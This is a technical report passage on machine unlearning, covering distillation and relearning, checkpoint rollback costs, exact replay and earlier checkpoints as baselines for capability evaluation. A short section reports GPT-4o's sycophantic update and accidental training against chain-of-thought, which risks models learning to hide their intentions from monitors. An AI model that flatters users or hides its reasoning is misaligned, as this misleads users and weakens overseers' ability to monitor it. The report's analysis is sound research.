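Lee and colleagues tested how quickly all three models relearned the unwanted skill. They trained each one on it for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one, at ten different learning rates, and took the best result at each step. The student that had started with the unwanted skill relearned it quickly, while the student that had started with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the teacher. The test was severe, since even the retrained reference reached 50% in arithmetic, according to the team's online post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

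This is strong evidence that matching outputs does not remove a skill. The two students had the same design, teacher and outputs, and differed mainly in their starting weights. A control task new to all the models would still help, because the student that started from trained weights may learn any new task faster.

The result casts doubt on both the teacher and the loss used in checkpoint activation transfer. An early checkpoint is a worse teacher than a retrained reference because it also lacks harmless knowledge and may already contain some knowledge of the unwanted topic. If the skill remains recoverable after imitating a perfect teacher, choosing a better checkpoint will not prevent its recovery.

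### Would matching every layer solve it?

Lee and colleagues matched only the final outputs, so their experiment does not directly test EleutherAI's proposal to match activations. Matching activations rules out some ways of hiding knowledge. In Rosati and colleagues' two-weight model, whose output is *a* × *b*, a large *b* makes relearning fast but does not affect the output while *a* = 0. If *b* is applied first, an input of 1 becomes *b* and then *a* × *b*. Requiring the intermediate value to match an ignorant teacher's would also fix *b*, so a model with a larger *b* than the teacher's would no longer match.

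In a real network, this only partly works. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons between the points where researchers usually record activations. Different weights inside the layer can produce the same activations at its end, just as different values of *b* produced the same output. The loss also constrains the model only on the forget texts, so the model might behave as required there and still be able to use the knowledge elsewhere.

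There may also be a shortcut that satisfies the loss at every layer. EleutherAI describes one for circuit breaking, in which an early layer could learn to recognise text on the unwanted topic and apply the same transformation to all of it. Later training could undo this by learning the reverse transformation. If the gap between the finished model's activations and the mapped ones is similar across forget texts, the student could close most of it by subtracting one fixed vector whenever the topic comes up. The RMU result shows how much knowledge can remain despite a vector like this. EleutherAI's solution for circuit breaking is to reward a different transformation for each text. Mapped checkpoint activations do differ from text to text, but their gaps from the finished model's activations could still be similar.

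Squared error also gives little weight to small differences. If the student differs from its target by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the smaller difference contributes about 0.01% of the loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that four existing losses, including RMU's, act mainly on the few directions in which activations vary most. Its method works on the directions in which they vary less, and models regained less accuracy in relearning tests when it was added. Specialised knowledge could easily lie in these directions, so an activation-matching loss may need to rescale them.

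The closest published relative of activation matching comes from image classification. *POUR* (2025) takes a classifier's final features and removes the component that distinguishes the unwanted class. With *P* for this removal, *f* for the original features and *s* for the student's, it then trains the student on the forget set to minimise

‖s(x) − P f(x)‖²

This training is meant to push the forgetting deeper into the network than removing a direction alone would. The target comes from the finished model, so there is no drift between checkpoints to correct and no loss of unrelated knowledge. But the direction removed must correspond to the unwanted class. A classifier has such a direction for every class, while a topic such as virology overlaps with many others.

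Glarou and Jaggi ran the experiment closest to EleutherAI's idea of using an early checkpoint as the teacher. It was one of the alternatives they found inferior to their own method. But their models had never trained normally on the unwanted medical documents, so the result shows little about whether imitation can remove knowledge a model already has.

EleutherAI's own analysis adds another reason for doubt. Unlearning did not resist relearning even without the retain term, which holds the model close to its original state and so might have kept the unlearning shallow. The team tuned several unlearning algorithms, repeated the unlearning without the term, and compared the resulting models' relearning with that of a filtered Deep Ignorance model. EleutherAI does not list the algorithms, so they may not include checkpoint activation transfer.

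Very precise changes may last, however, even without extensive damage to the weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) put a model through 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning test. Forgetting generally survived the test if it happened before the error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible if it happened later.

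Checkpoint activation transfer could benefit from this only if its targets were equally precise. They were in the toxin example, but in practice the map has errors and the checkpoint also lacks harmless knowledge related to the topic, so the targets would probably disturb the retain set by more than 0.1%. Precise targets may also have a drawback, because they require only a small change. Among the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, those whose weights had moved least relearned most fully.

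Researchers could test this directly with the Deep Ignorance models. They could train one copy of the unfiltered model to match an early checkpoint's outputs and another to match its mapped activations, then run the same relearning tests on both. They could repeat the experiment with a fully trained filtered model as the teacher. If the filtered model's student also relearned quickly, the problem would be matching activations. If only the early checkpoint's student did, the likely cause would be the checkpoint's remaining knowledge or its greater distance from the unfiltered model.

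### Copying into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' results with their other student, which started from random weights, suggest a different solution. Distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's outputs, seems to pass on what the teacher does without passing on everything in its weights. A developer without a retrained reference could use an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted skill in the finished model, then distil the result into a fresh network.

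The team tried this with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training the model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on the forget set. In both the language and the arithmetic experiments, the distilled students relearned more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were close to the retrained reference.

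RMU did worst in arithmetic. Accuracy had started at about 87% on both the unwanted skill, multiplication and division, and the wanted one, addition and subtraction. In the first step, RMU had lowered these to 6.8% and 62%, while the uncertainty method had lowered them to 1.3% and 80%. The researchers suggest that the student's resistance depends on how well the first step separates the two skills.

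A teacher can also reveal the knowledge through its predictions on text that seems harmless. The team's post describes a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret one but keeps a sentence that begins "The company's data centre is in" and names the other location. A teacher trained on both locations will give some probability to each after "in", and the student learns from those probabilities.

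In an experiment with simple children's stories, researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write stories involving trees, then distilled the result into another small model. The student relearned the ability quickly, which the researchers say would not have happened if it had been trained on filtered data.

Distillation into a fresh network takes a lot of compute. In these experiments, each student trained for as many steps as the original model had. The researchers had expected distillation to be faster, and suggest they may have undertrained the original models or used a poor setting for the distillation loss.

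### UNDO damages the weights first

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Instead of starting from nothing, the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. The student is the unlearned model when α = 0 and a fresh network when α = β = 1.

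With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of −0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.302. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and β turned out to matter much less than α. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skill or has gone through the pretraining data once.

More damage slowed relearning but required more training to repair. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of the retrained reference with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

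The results were weaker on a more realistic model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. The team distilled it on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used in its original training. The table gives its accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Damage (α) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The team therefore used α = 0.25 for the WMDP tests. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, and expect a developer with the original data and more computing power to do better. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from these results how much repair a frontier model would need.

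A reader of the team's post objected that achieving even half the resistance of filtering takes about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which the reader called "brutally expensive". The reader also suggested that a classifier trained on a few labelled examples could pick out the harmful tokens during distillation, with much the same effect as the unlearning step. The researchers replied that a classifier would miss small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text, which may matter, but they had not tested this.

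### An early checkpoint as the student

UNDO damages everything the model has learned, including grammar and arithmetic, and then has to restore it. An early checkpoint already has many of those basic abilities and has had less training on the dangerous topic. A developer could therefore suppress the topic in the finished model and distil the result into the checkpoint. EleutherAI did the reverse, using an early checkpoint as the teacher and the finished model as the student.

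This avoids the main problem that oracle matching exposed, because the student's weights would not come from a model that had fully learned the topic. It also needs no affine map, since the student only has to match the teacher's predictions. It would probably take more compute than UNDO but less than training from scratch, depending on how early the checkpoint is.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a finished model can be trained to imitate its own earlier ignorance. Lee and colleagues tried random, damaged and fully trained starting weights, but not an early checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues ran existing unlearning methods at early checkpoints, but they added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, whose weights still contained the knowledge.

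The student's knowledge would matter more in this arrangement than in EleutherAI's. With shuffled data, even an early checkpoint has trained on some text about the topic. If it has stored facts that it cannot yet express, distillation could make them easier to express by improving the student's general abilities. A developer would need to run relearning tests on the checkpoint before using it, not just check that it scores near chance.

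The two models' shared history is another risk. Experiments on subliminal learning have found that a student can pick up a teacher's hidden traits from apparently unrelated text, but only when both began from the same weights. One explanation is that imitating the teacher's outputs then tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. The teacher's later training began from the early checkpoint, so distilling into that checkpoint might rebuild some of the suppressed knowledge even if the teacher never displays it. A student with unrelated random weights should largely avoid this risk. The effect might be weak, though, after hundreds of billions of tokens of training, when the two models' weights may be far apart.

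A small version of Lee and colleagues' language experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would save checkpoints early in an English-only stage, add Korean later, suppress it in the finished model, and distil the result into both a saved checkpoint and a randomly initialised network. If both students relearned Korean equally slowly, shared history would not be a serious problem. Repeating the experiment with Korean mixed in from the beginning would show how much early exposure to Korean the method can tolerate.

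## What does it take to return to a checkpoint and train again without the data?

Model State Arithmetic and checkpoint activation transfer both modify the finished model, so unwanted knowledge may survive in its weights. A model rolled back to a clean checkpoint and retrained without the forget set never trains on that data, but the developer has to repeat all the harmless training that came after the checkpoint. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by organising training so that less needs repeating, or by accepting a model that only approximates the retrained reference.

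### Splitting the data into shards and slices

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to prepare for deletion requests before training starts, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every answer. Each document influences only the model trained on its shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that model.

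The developer also divides each shard into slices. Training starts on the first slice, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. When someone requests a document's deletion, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved just before that document's slice was added.

Suppose we split 12,000 documents into four shards of 3,000, and each shard into three slices of 1,000. One model trains on each shard, adding a slice at each stage and making one pass through all the slices added so far. Training one model takes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 document readings, so training all four takes 24,000.

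| Slice with the deleted document | Readings to repeat | Speed-up over retraining all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 3,000 | 8 times |
| Second | 5,000 | 4.8 times |
| First | 6,000 | 4 times |
| Average | 4,667 | 5.1 times |

Most of the saving in computation comes from sharding. With *R* slices, a deletion takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the computation needed to retrain one shard's model, so slicing can make deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average. The speedup is limited because every deletion requires repeating the last stage, which is the longest.

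Sharding helps less when many requests arrive together. If *K* requests fall at random on *S* shards, the expected share of models to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards, one deletion request requires retraining 5% of them, and 60 requests spread at random require retraining about 95% on average. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are more than about three requests per shard.

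With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset with 1,000 classes, deletion was only 1.36 times faster. The share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses also fell by more than 19 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each class. In another experiment, starting every model from one already trained on public data greatly reduced this loss, but the method could then delete only the data added afterwards.

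The method is poorly suited to large language models. With 20 shards, the developer would have to train 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them to generate each word. Slicing works with a single model, but its average gain is small.

### Going back part of the way and adding noise

*Rewind-to-Delete*, by Siqiao Mu and Diego Klabjan, keeps a single model and does not need a clean checkpoint. It assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, so every checkpoint after the start has been trained on the forget set. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing training without the forget set reduces its influence, and random noise hides what remains.

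The developer trains for *T* steps and saves the weights *K* steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads that checkpoint, takes *K* steps on the retain set alone, and adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each weight. The developer also adds the same amount of noise to the original model before anyone uses it.

The guarantee is the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning given earlier, with the noise also added to the retrained reference. Apart from an allowance of δ, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under rewinding as under retraining, or the reverse. For example, if ε = 0.5 and δ is negligible, an outcome with a 10% chance under retraining has at most a 16.5% chance under rewinding. Even someone who inspected the weights would find it hard to tell which procedure produced them.

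For *n* training examples, of which *m* are to be deleted, the guarantee requires noise of

σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] × (1 + ηL)^K

*G* bounds the size of any example's gradient, *L* bounds how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and η is the learning rate. A stricter guarantee (a smaller ε) or a larger forget set requires more noise. Rewinding further reduces the noise needed, and at K = T the procedure becomes full retraining with no noise.

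However, rewinding much further reduces the required noise only slightly. The table applies the formula to a forget set of 1% of the data, with ηL = 0.01.

| Share of training repeated | Noise needed, 100-step run | Noise needed, 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 62% | 94% |
| 90% | 15% | 58% |
| 99% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

In the longer training run, repeating half of the steps reduces the noise by only about 6%, because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which a small difference between two runs grows exponentially, even during the repeated steps. Real runs may diverge much less.

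Mu and Klabjan's method also requires a constant learning rate and excludes Adam, the type of optimizer used to train most language models. They tested it on a network with 136,386 weights that predicted the length of hospital stays, and on one with 11 million weights that labelled photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They used large batches instead of the full dataset. The photograph model took 4.57 hours to train, and repeating 19% of the steps took 0.91 hours. But the models performed reasonably only at very high values of ε. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that ε at such values is useful for comparing settings but has no specific theoretical meaning.

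Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the guarantee to stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random batch. Two runs can then drift apart by chance as well as because of the deleted data. The proof pairs runs that draw the same batches wherever possible and finds an upper limit Σ on the average distance between their final weights. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds Σ/δ with a probability of at most δ. This gives an (ε, 2δ) guarantee with noise of

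σ = Σ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (εδ)

Because of the extra δ in the denominator, the method needs 1,000 times as much noise at δ = 0.001 as it would if the distance were certain never to exceed Σ.

How fast Σ shrinks depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, and the weights stay in a bounded region, Σ is proportional to T − K. Repeating half the training then halves the noise. If the bowl is steep enough everywhere, all runs move toward the same lowest point, and a fixed number of repeated steps is enough regardless of the original run's length. The loss of a neural network has neither shape, so its noise falls slowly, as the table shows.

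Mu and Klabjan also compared rewinding with simply training the finished model further on the retain set. For the hospital data, rewinding moved the model towards the retrained reference, while further training moved it away from both the reference and the original model. For the photographs, further training barely changed the model. Rewinding lowered its performance on the deleted photographs but brought its weights no closer to the reference. An earlier checkpoint therefore seems a better starting point than the finished model, although the theory offers no practical guarantee for a network the size of a language model.

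### Replaying a run exactly

A developer with a clean checkpoint doesn't need to add noise, but "training again without the data" can describe many different runs. If the remaining documents move up to fill the gaps, every later batch changes, and so do the random numbers used with it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) takes as its target a run that repeats the original with everything in the same place, except that the deleted examples contribute nothing.

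The developer has to prepare for this during the original run. For each microbatch, a small group of examples processed together, the log records

- the identifiers of the examples, in order
- the random seed and the learning rate
- which optimizer step the microbatch belongs to, and whether it completes that step.

The developer also needs a clean checkpoint that includes the optimizer state, and must use the same software, processor type and numerical settings as before.

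During the replay, the program replaces each deleted example with dummy text and multiplies its loss by zero. The original run must add up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because with averaging, deleting one of four examples would raise each remaining example's share of the loss from a quarter to a third. If an optimizer step contained only deleted examples, the program skips it, because the optimizer's running averages could otherwise change the model's weights even with a gradient of zero.

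Abdullah X tested this on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights and a Llama model with about a billion. Every replay matched a separate run of the same target bit for bit, including the optimizer state. For the largest model, the log and the list of identifiers took up 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Closing the gaps left by the deleted examples produced different weights, although that would also have been a legitimate way to retrain.

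These were short runs of at most 1,266 optimizer steps on a single processor, starting from pretrained models. Large training runs use thousands of processors, and the order in which they combine their results can change the rounding. The replay and the run it was checked against also shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both equally.

An exact replay may barely change what a model does. Replaying the Llama model's training without 400 of the 4,000 TOFU questions hardly changed the distribution of its scores on those questions. The largest gap between the old and new distributions was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both differed from a separately trained reference by about 0.21. The learning rate was very low, so the model may never have learned much about the invented authors. Abdullah X did not test the model before this training and draws no conclusion about forgetting.

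### When nobody kept the checkpoint

If the developer did not save the right checkpoint, it may be possible to calculate one. A step of gradient descent gives θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇f(θₜ), where ∇f is the gradient. Rearranging gives

θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + η∇f(θₜ)

The unknown θₜ appears on both sides of the equation, so the developer has to solve for it. *Rewind-to-Delete* shows that the equation has a unique solution if the learning rate is below 1/L.

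In the one-weight model from earlier sections, each step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the label. With a label of 1, a weight of 0.5 moves to 0.55. Solving 0.55 = w + 0.1 × (1 − w) for w recovers 0.5 exactly. Gradient ascent would instead use the gradient at 0.55 and arrive at 0.505. Such errors could add up over many steps.

This works only for plain gradient descent with the full training data. To undo a language model's training, the developer would also need the batch order and the optimizer's past states, and a developer who had saved those would probably have saved checkpoints too.

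*Learning to Rewind via Iterative Prediction of past Weights for Practical Unlearning* (Jang, Kim and Youn, 2025) estimates a model's earlier weights without reconstructing each training step. The method fine-tunes the model on the unwanted data, uses the resulting changes to predict what the weights would have been when the model had learned less of that data, and repeats. Jang, Kim and Youn report that this removed the side effects of problematic data across several architectures and tasks. But the predicted weights may not match any state the model was ever in, so they don't provide the same assurance as a saved clean checkpoint.

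### How much training has to be repeated

How much training a rollback has to repeat depends on when the first unwanted document entered training. The following estimates use realistic figures from the Olmo 3 run described at the start of the report. They assume that every token before fine-tuning takes the same compute, that a checkpoint exists from immediately before that document, and that the developer repeats all later stages.

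| First unwanted document | Days to repeat | Cost | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of fine-tuning | 9 | $0.44 million | 16% |
| Start of midtraining | 11 | $0.56 million | 20% |
| Nine-tenths of the way through pretraining | 16 | $0.78 million | 28% |
| Halfway through pretraining | 34 | $1.66 million | 60% |
| One-tenth of the way through pretraining | 52 | $2.53 million | 92% |
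| 1,000 documents spread through pretraining | 56 | $2.75 million | 99.9% |

The last row follows from the earlier calculation of when a topic first appears in shuffled data. If a run uses each document once, removing *m* randomly placed documents means repeating about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one document and 95% for 20.

Abdullah X's experiments show the same pattern, with some extra retraining because checkpoints were saved only every 250 steps. Deleting 203 examples from late in the run meant repeating 41% of it, and deleting 203 from the middle meant repeating 80%. Deleting 20 examples from the beginning required a complete rerun, as did deleting 5% of the examples at random. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, the replay after a random deletion took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

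Handling requests in batches reduces the amount of retraining. Ten requests, each for one document at a random position in the training data, would take about five full runs' worth of retraining if the developer rolled back separately for each. Handled together, they would take about 91% of one run, because the developer would roll back only once, to a checkpoint before the earliest document. However, the people making the requests would have to wait. After each rollback, the developer also has to delete the old checkpoints that the documents influenced and save new ones.

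The cost is why Rezaei and colleagues use the checkpoint only to compute a forget vector.

Rollback is more practical when the developer knows exactly when a fault began. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies models whose training data an attacker has corrupted for a limited period. It restores the checkpoint from just before the attack, repeats the affected epochs (passes over the data) with clean data, and uses the result as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. The amount of retraining is the number of those epochs multiplied by the number of batches in each. If training had continued after the attack, the developer would have to repeat that later training too.

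### Keeping sensitive data for the last stage

A developer can reduce the retraining that a rollback requires by introducing the riskiest data later in training. By the estimates above, removing a collection that first appears in midtraining would take a fifth as much retraining as removing one scattered through pretraining.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for SISA. If the developer can predict who is likely to request deletion, putting those people's data together in small shards means that most of the other models don't need retraining. On simple tasks, this reduced accuracy little or not at all. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people who get unfair predictions from a model may be more likely to withdraw their data, and that grouping them could make the predictions less fair.

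Nobody appears to have held sensitive data until the end of a large language model's training, rolled back to a checkpoint from before it was added, and compared the result with a model retrained without that data. O'Brien and colleagues added academic papers late in training, which left a suitable checkpoint, but they were not testing deletion.

One drawback of this arrangement is that the developer must predict which data will cause trouble and remove any copies from the earlier stages. Another is that data the model sees last has the least time to fade in the way Chang and colleagues measured, so a model trained on private records at the end might reveal more of them before anyone requests deletion.

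For a dangerous topic, the developer would need a filter like the one used for the Deep Ignorance models, but could move the flagged documents to the final stage of training instead of discarding them. The checkpoint saved before that stage would have been trained only on the filtered data, which would still include any dangerous documents the filter missed. Moving the documents makes sense only if someone needs the knowledge, such as when the developer wants to offer one version to approved biologists and another to the public. Otherwise, it would be simpler to leave them out.

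### Rollbacks that developers have reported

Developers often go back to an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike, which is unrelated to unwanted knowledge. In a loss spike, the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, and training may not recover. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google had roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights. Its engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. Meta's engineers handled similar problems with the OPT model by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

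More recently, *K2-V2* (2025) let training continue through a narrow spike but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a detailed account for a model with 375 billion weights. The engineers usually responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, but they went back to an older one 40 times, in 35 cases after a spike. The longest rollback was 4,217 steps. Once, the run restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times and got past the trouble only after the engineers went back to step 200,000.

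Skipping the batch that triggers a loss spike may not prevent further spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tried restoring an earlier optimizer state and skipping any batch with an unusually high loss, but the spikes soon returned. The paper suggests that the cause lies in the weights and optimizer state, not in individual batches. An engineer who blames the last batch before a fault may therefore remove the wrong data and return to a checkpoint that is too recent.

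These restarts show that developers can resume large runs from recent checkpoints, but not that they keep checkpoints from months earlier. They also complicate the record of what a model has learned, because training discarded in a rollback has no direct effect on the finished weights. A log of the data order therefore has to show which parts of the run the developer kept.

OpenAI's best-known rollback replaced a deployed model with an earlier version. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company was testing new fixes and changing how it used feedback. OpenAI could act within days because it still had the finished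 earlier model and did not have to train a new one first.

A rollback here means discarding a stretch of training because of what it taught the model, then training again without the fault. No laboratory appears to have publicly reported one in 2025 or 2026, although some have reported faults that might have justified it. Several companies avoid grading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded this reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

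Anthropic made a similar mistake, accidentally training against the chain of thought, in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The report counts at least two independent incidents at the company. If the affected episodes were scattered through reinforcement learning, the first would have come almost immediately, so restarting from a checkpoint before it would have meant repeating nearly the whole stage, though not pretraining.

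### What a rollback cannot reach

A rollback replaces only the copies the developer controls. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old model and any versions they built from it. Even within the company, the deleted documents may remain in backups and caches, and older checkpoints trained on them still carry their influence. The replay log also keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, and Abdullah X suggests replacing these with coded labels if they could reveal who someone is.

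Other models may have learned from the old model's outputs, as in Lee and colleagues' example of the secret data centre. If a faulty model generated training examples for its successor, the developer would have to add those examples to the successor's forget set and roll that model back as well. The same applies if the faulty model graded the successor's answers, since its mistakes could have shaped what the successor learned. The developer therefore needs records of which model produced each example and score.

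Someone who kept the old model, or enough of its outputs, might also be able to work out whose data the developer had removed. *Rewind-to-Delete* tested two attacks on the photograph model after it had been completely retrained without the deleted people. The attacks tried to distinguish those people's photographs from photographs of people neither model had trained on. The attack that used only the new model's outputs scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The one that compared the old and new models' outputs scored 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. The paper warns that other differences between the two groups of photographs may have inflated the second score.

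## Can an earlier checkpoint serve as the baseline in a capability evaluation?

A developer with no plans to edit or retrain a finished model can still use its old checkpoints to interpret test scores. The developer can't tell from a score of 50% on a hacking test which stage of training produced the ability, whether the model had already seen the questions, or whether it is doing worse than it could. Giving the same test to an earlier checkpoint can help determine all three, if the test brings out the abilities of both models equally well.

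### Measuring what a stage of training added

Scores from before and after a stage of training are hard to compare on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps, such as reading files and running commands. The usual test programs send instructions in a chat format, so a pretraining checkpoint may fail only because its commands are malformed.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, avoided this problem without further training. They tested nine pretraining checkpoints of a model with 30 billion weights on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They gave each checkpoint the beginning of a work log to continue, rather than instructions. The log alternated between written reasoning and commands enclosed in labelled tags. Whenever the checkpoint finished writing a command, the test program ran it and added the result to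 the log, and the checkpoint continued from there, for up to 30 steps.

The first three steps of each log came from a model trained to follow instructions. These steps showed the format and sometimes pointed to relevant files, but the researchers checked that they did not reveal the solution. The program also gave a single hint if a checkpoint submitted its work without changing any files, and another if it kept repeating a command.

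The model fixed 10.15% of bugs on one attempt at the end of the second training stage, 27.30% at the end of the third, and 30.65% at the end of the fifth. The third stage was the first to include logs of agents at work, but it also increased the length of the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The comparison therefore shows the gain from the whole stage, but not how much of it came from the logs.

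Qin and colleagues also tested most stages at the two-thirds point. The table shows how much scores changed over the last third of each stage, in percentage points, compared with the model's average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

| Stage | Software bugs | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1: general pretraining | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2: annealing, with questions and instructions | +0.73 | +2.31 |
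| 3: agent logs and longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4: still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

An evaluator using only the conventional tests would have concluded that almost nothing changed late in stage 3. The software gains in stages 2 and 4 are small enough to be due to chance, even with 4,000 attempts per checkpoint.

Evaluators can also use the logs to see what kind of progress a checkpoint made. During the second stage, the model mostly learned to use the tools correctly. The share of valid commands rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, but the model still fixed few bugs. In the third stage, it began to edit files and test its changes much more often, and the share of attempts that produced a usable change to the software rose from 36.33% to 63.88%.

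### Unequal elicitation inflates the gain

The result of a before-and-after comparison depends heavily on how well the test suits each model. Qin and colleagues used 100 of the bugs to try several log formats on two other pretrained models, including JSON (a strict format for structured data), Markdown (a simple way of formatting text), and XML (which marks each part of a text with tags).

| Test setup | Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | MiMo-V2.5 |
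|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown and XML, without the three opening steps | 24.00% | 28.00% |

The Qwen model's score ranged from 4.33% to 33% although its weights never changed. If an evaluator had tested it in JSON before a training stage and in the best format afterwards, its score would have risen by nearly 29 points even if the training had no effect.

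In general, if *h* is the amount of ability that a test fails to bring out,

measured gain = true gain + *h* before − *h* after

Suppose the Qwen model's full ability is 33%, and further training raises it to 45%, a true gain of 12 points. The JSON format lowers the score before this training by 28.67 points, to 4.33%. The later test understates ability by only 2 points, giving a score of 43%, so the measured gain is 38.67 points. The measured gain is usually too large, because later training makes a model easier to test. It can also be too small, for example if the finished model refuses to answer.

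A chat prompt suits a finished model much better than a pretrained one, so using the same prompt for both does not solve the problem. When Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after later training, they gave the pretrained models a few solved examples, only to teach the format. They also had to cut off the output after each answer, because the pretrained models sometimes went on to generate a new question.

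Tailoring the test to each model makes the scores harder to compare. Qin and colleagues compared two pretrained models with their finished versions, which used the ordinary chat-based test program. The Qwen model's score rose from 34.23% before later training to 49.40% after it, and MiMo's rose from 37.70% to 74.00%. The pretrained models had the help of three opening steps, but the unfamiliar task may have hindered them, so the true gains could be larger or smaller than these scores suggest. Qin and colleagues therefore present the comparison as descriptive, not as an estimate of what later training added.

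Another approach is to fine-tune both models on the same examples before testing them. Snell and colleagues did this with every checkpoint they compared. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on the same 70,000 examples. The weakest model's score rose from 7.12% to 18.70%, while the strongest model's rose only from 34.23% to 37.47%. The order of the four did not change, but the gap shrank from 27 percentage points to 19. Part of the original gap may have reflected how well each model handled the test, although the weakest model may also have had more to learn from the examples.

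This approach, known as "train-before-test", measures what a model can do after some fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning the same model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores. In some cases, suitable training data may not exist. For instance, MMLU tests general knowledge, but the training data supplied with it focuses on reading comprehension.

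An evaluator can reduce the error by putting the same effort into finding the best setup for each model and by reporting how much the scores varied between setups. If the early checkpoint's score ranges from 4% to 33% depending on the format, a 10-point gain measured in a single format is weak evidence of improved capability.

### Detecting memorised or leaked test questions

A model may also improve on a test because its training data included the questions or text containing the answers, which evaluators call contamination. An earlier checkpoint can help detect contamination because a model usually predicts text better after training on it.

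General improvement in the model also lowers the loss (the prediction error), so the evaluator needs a control text that is similar to the suspect text but was definitely not in the training data.

| | Loss before the stage | Loss after the stage | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect text | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Matched control text | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

General improvement accounts for a fall of about 0.4, which leaves an excess fall of 0.4. If the losses are in nats per token, the model now gives each suspect token about 1.5 times the probability expected from general improvement alone. Comparing only the final losses would give a difference of 0.5, which includes the 0.1 by which the suspect text was already easier to predict before the stage began.

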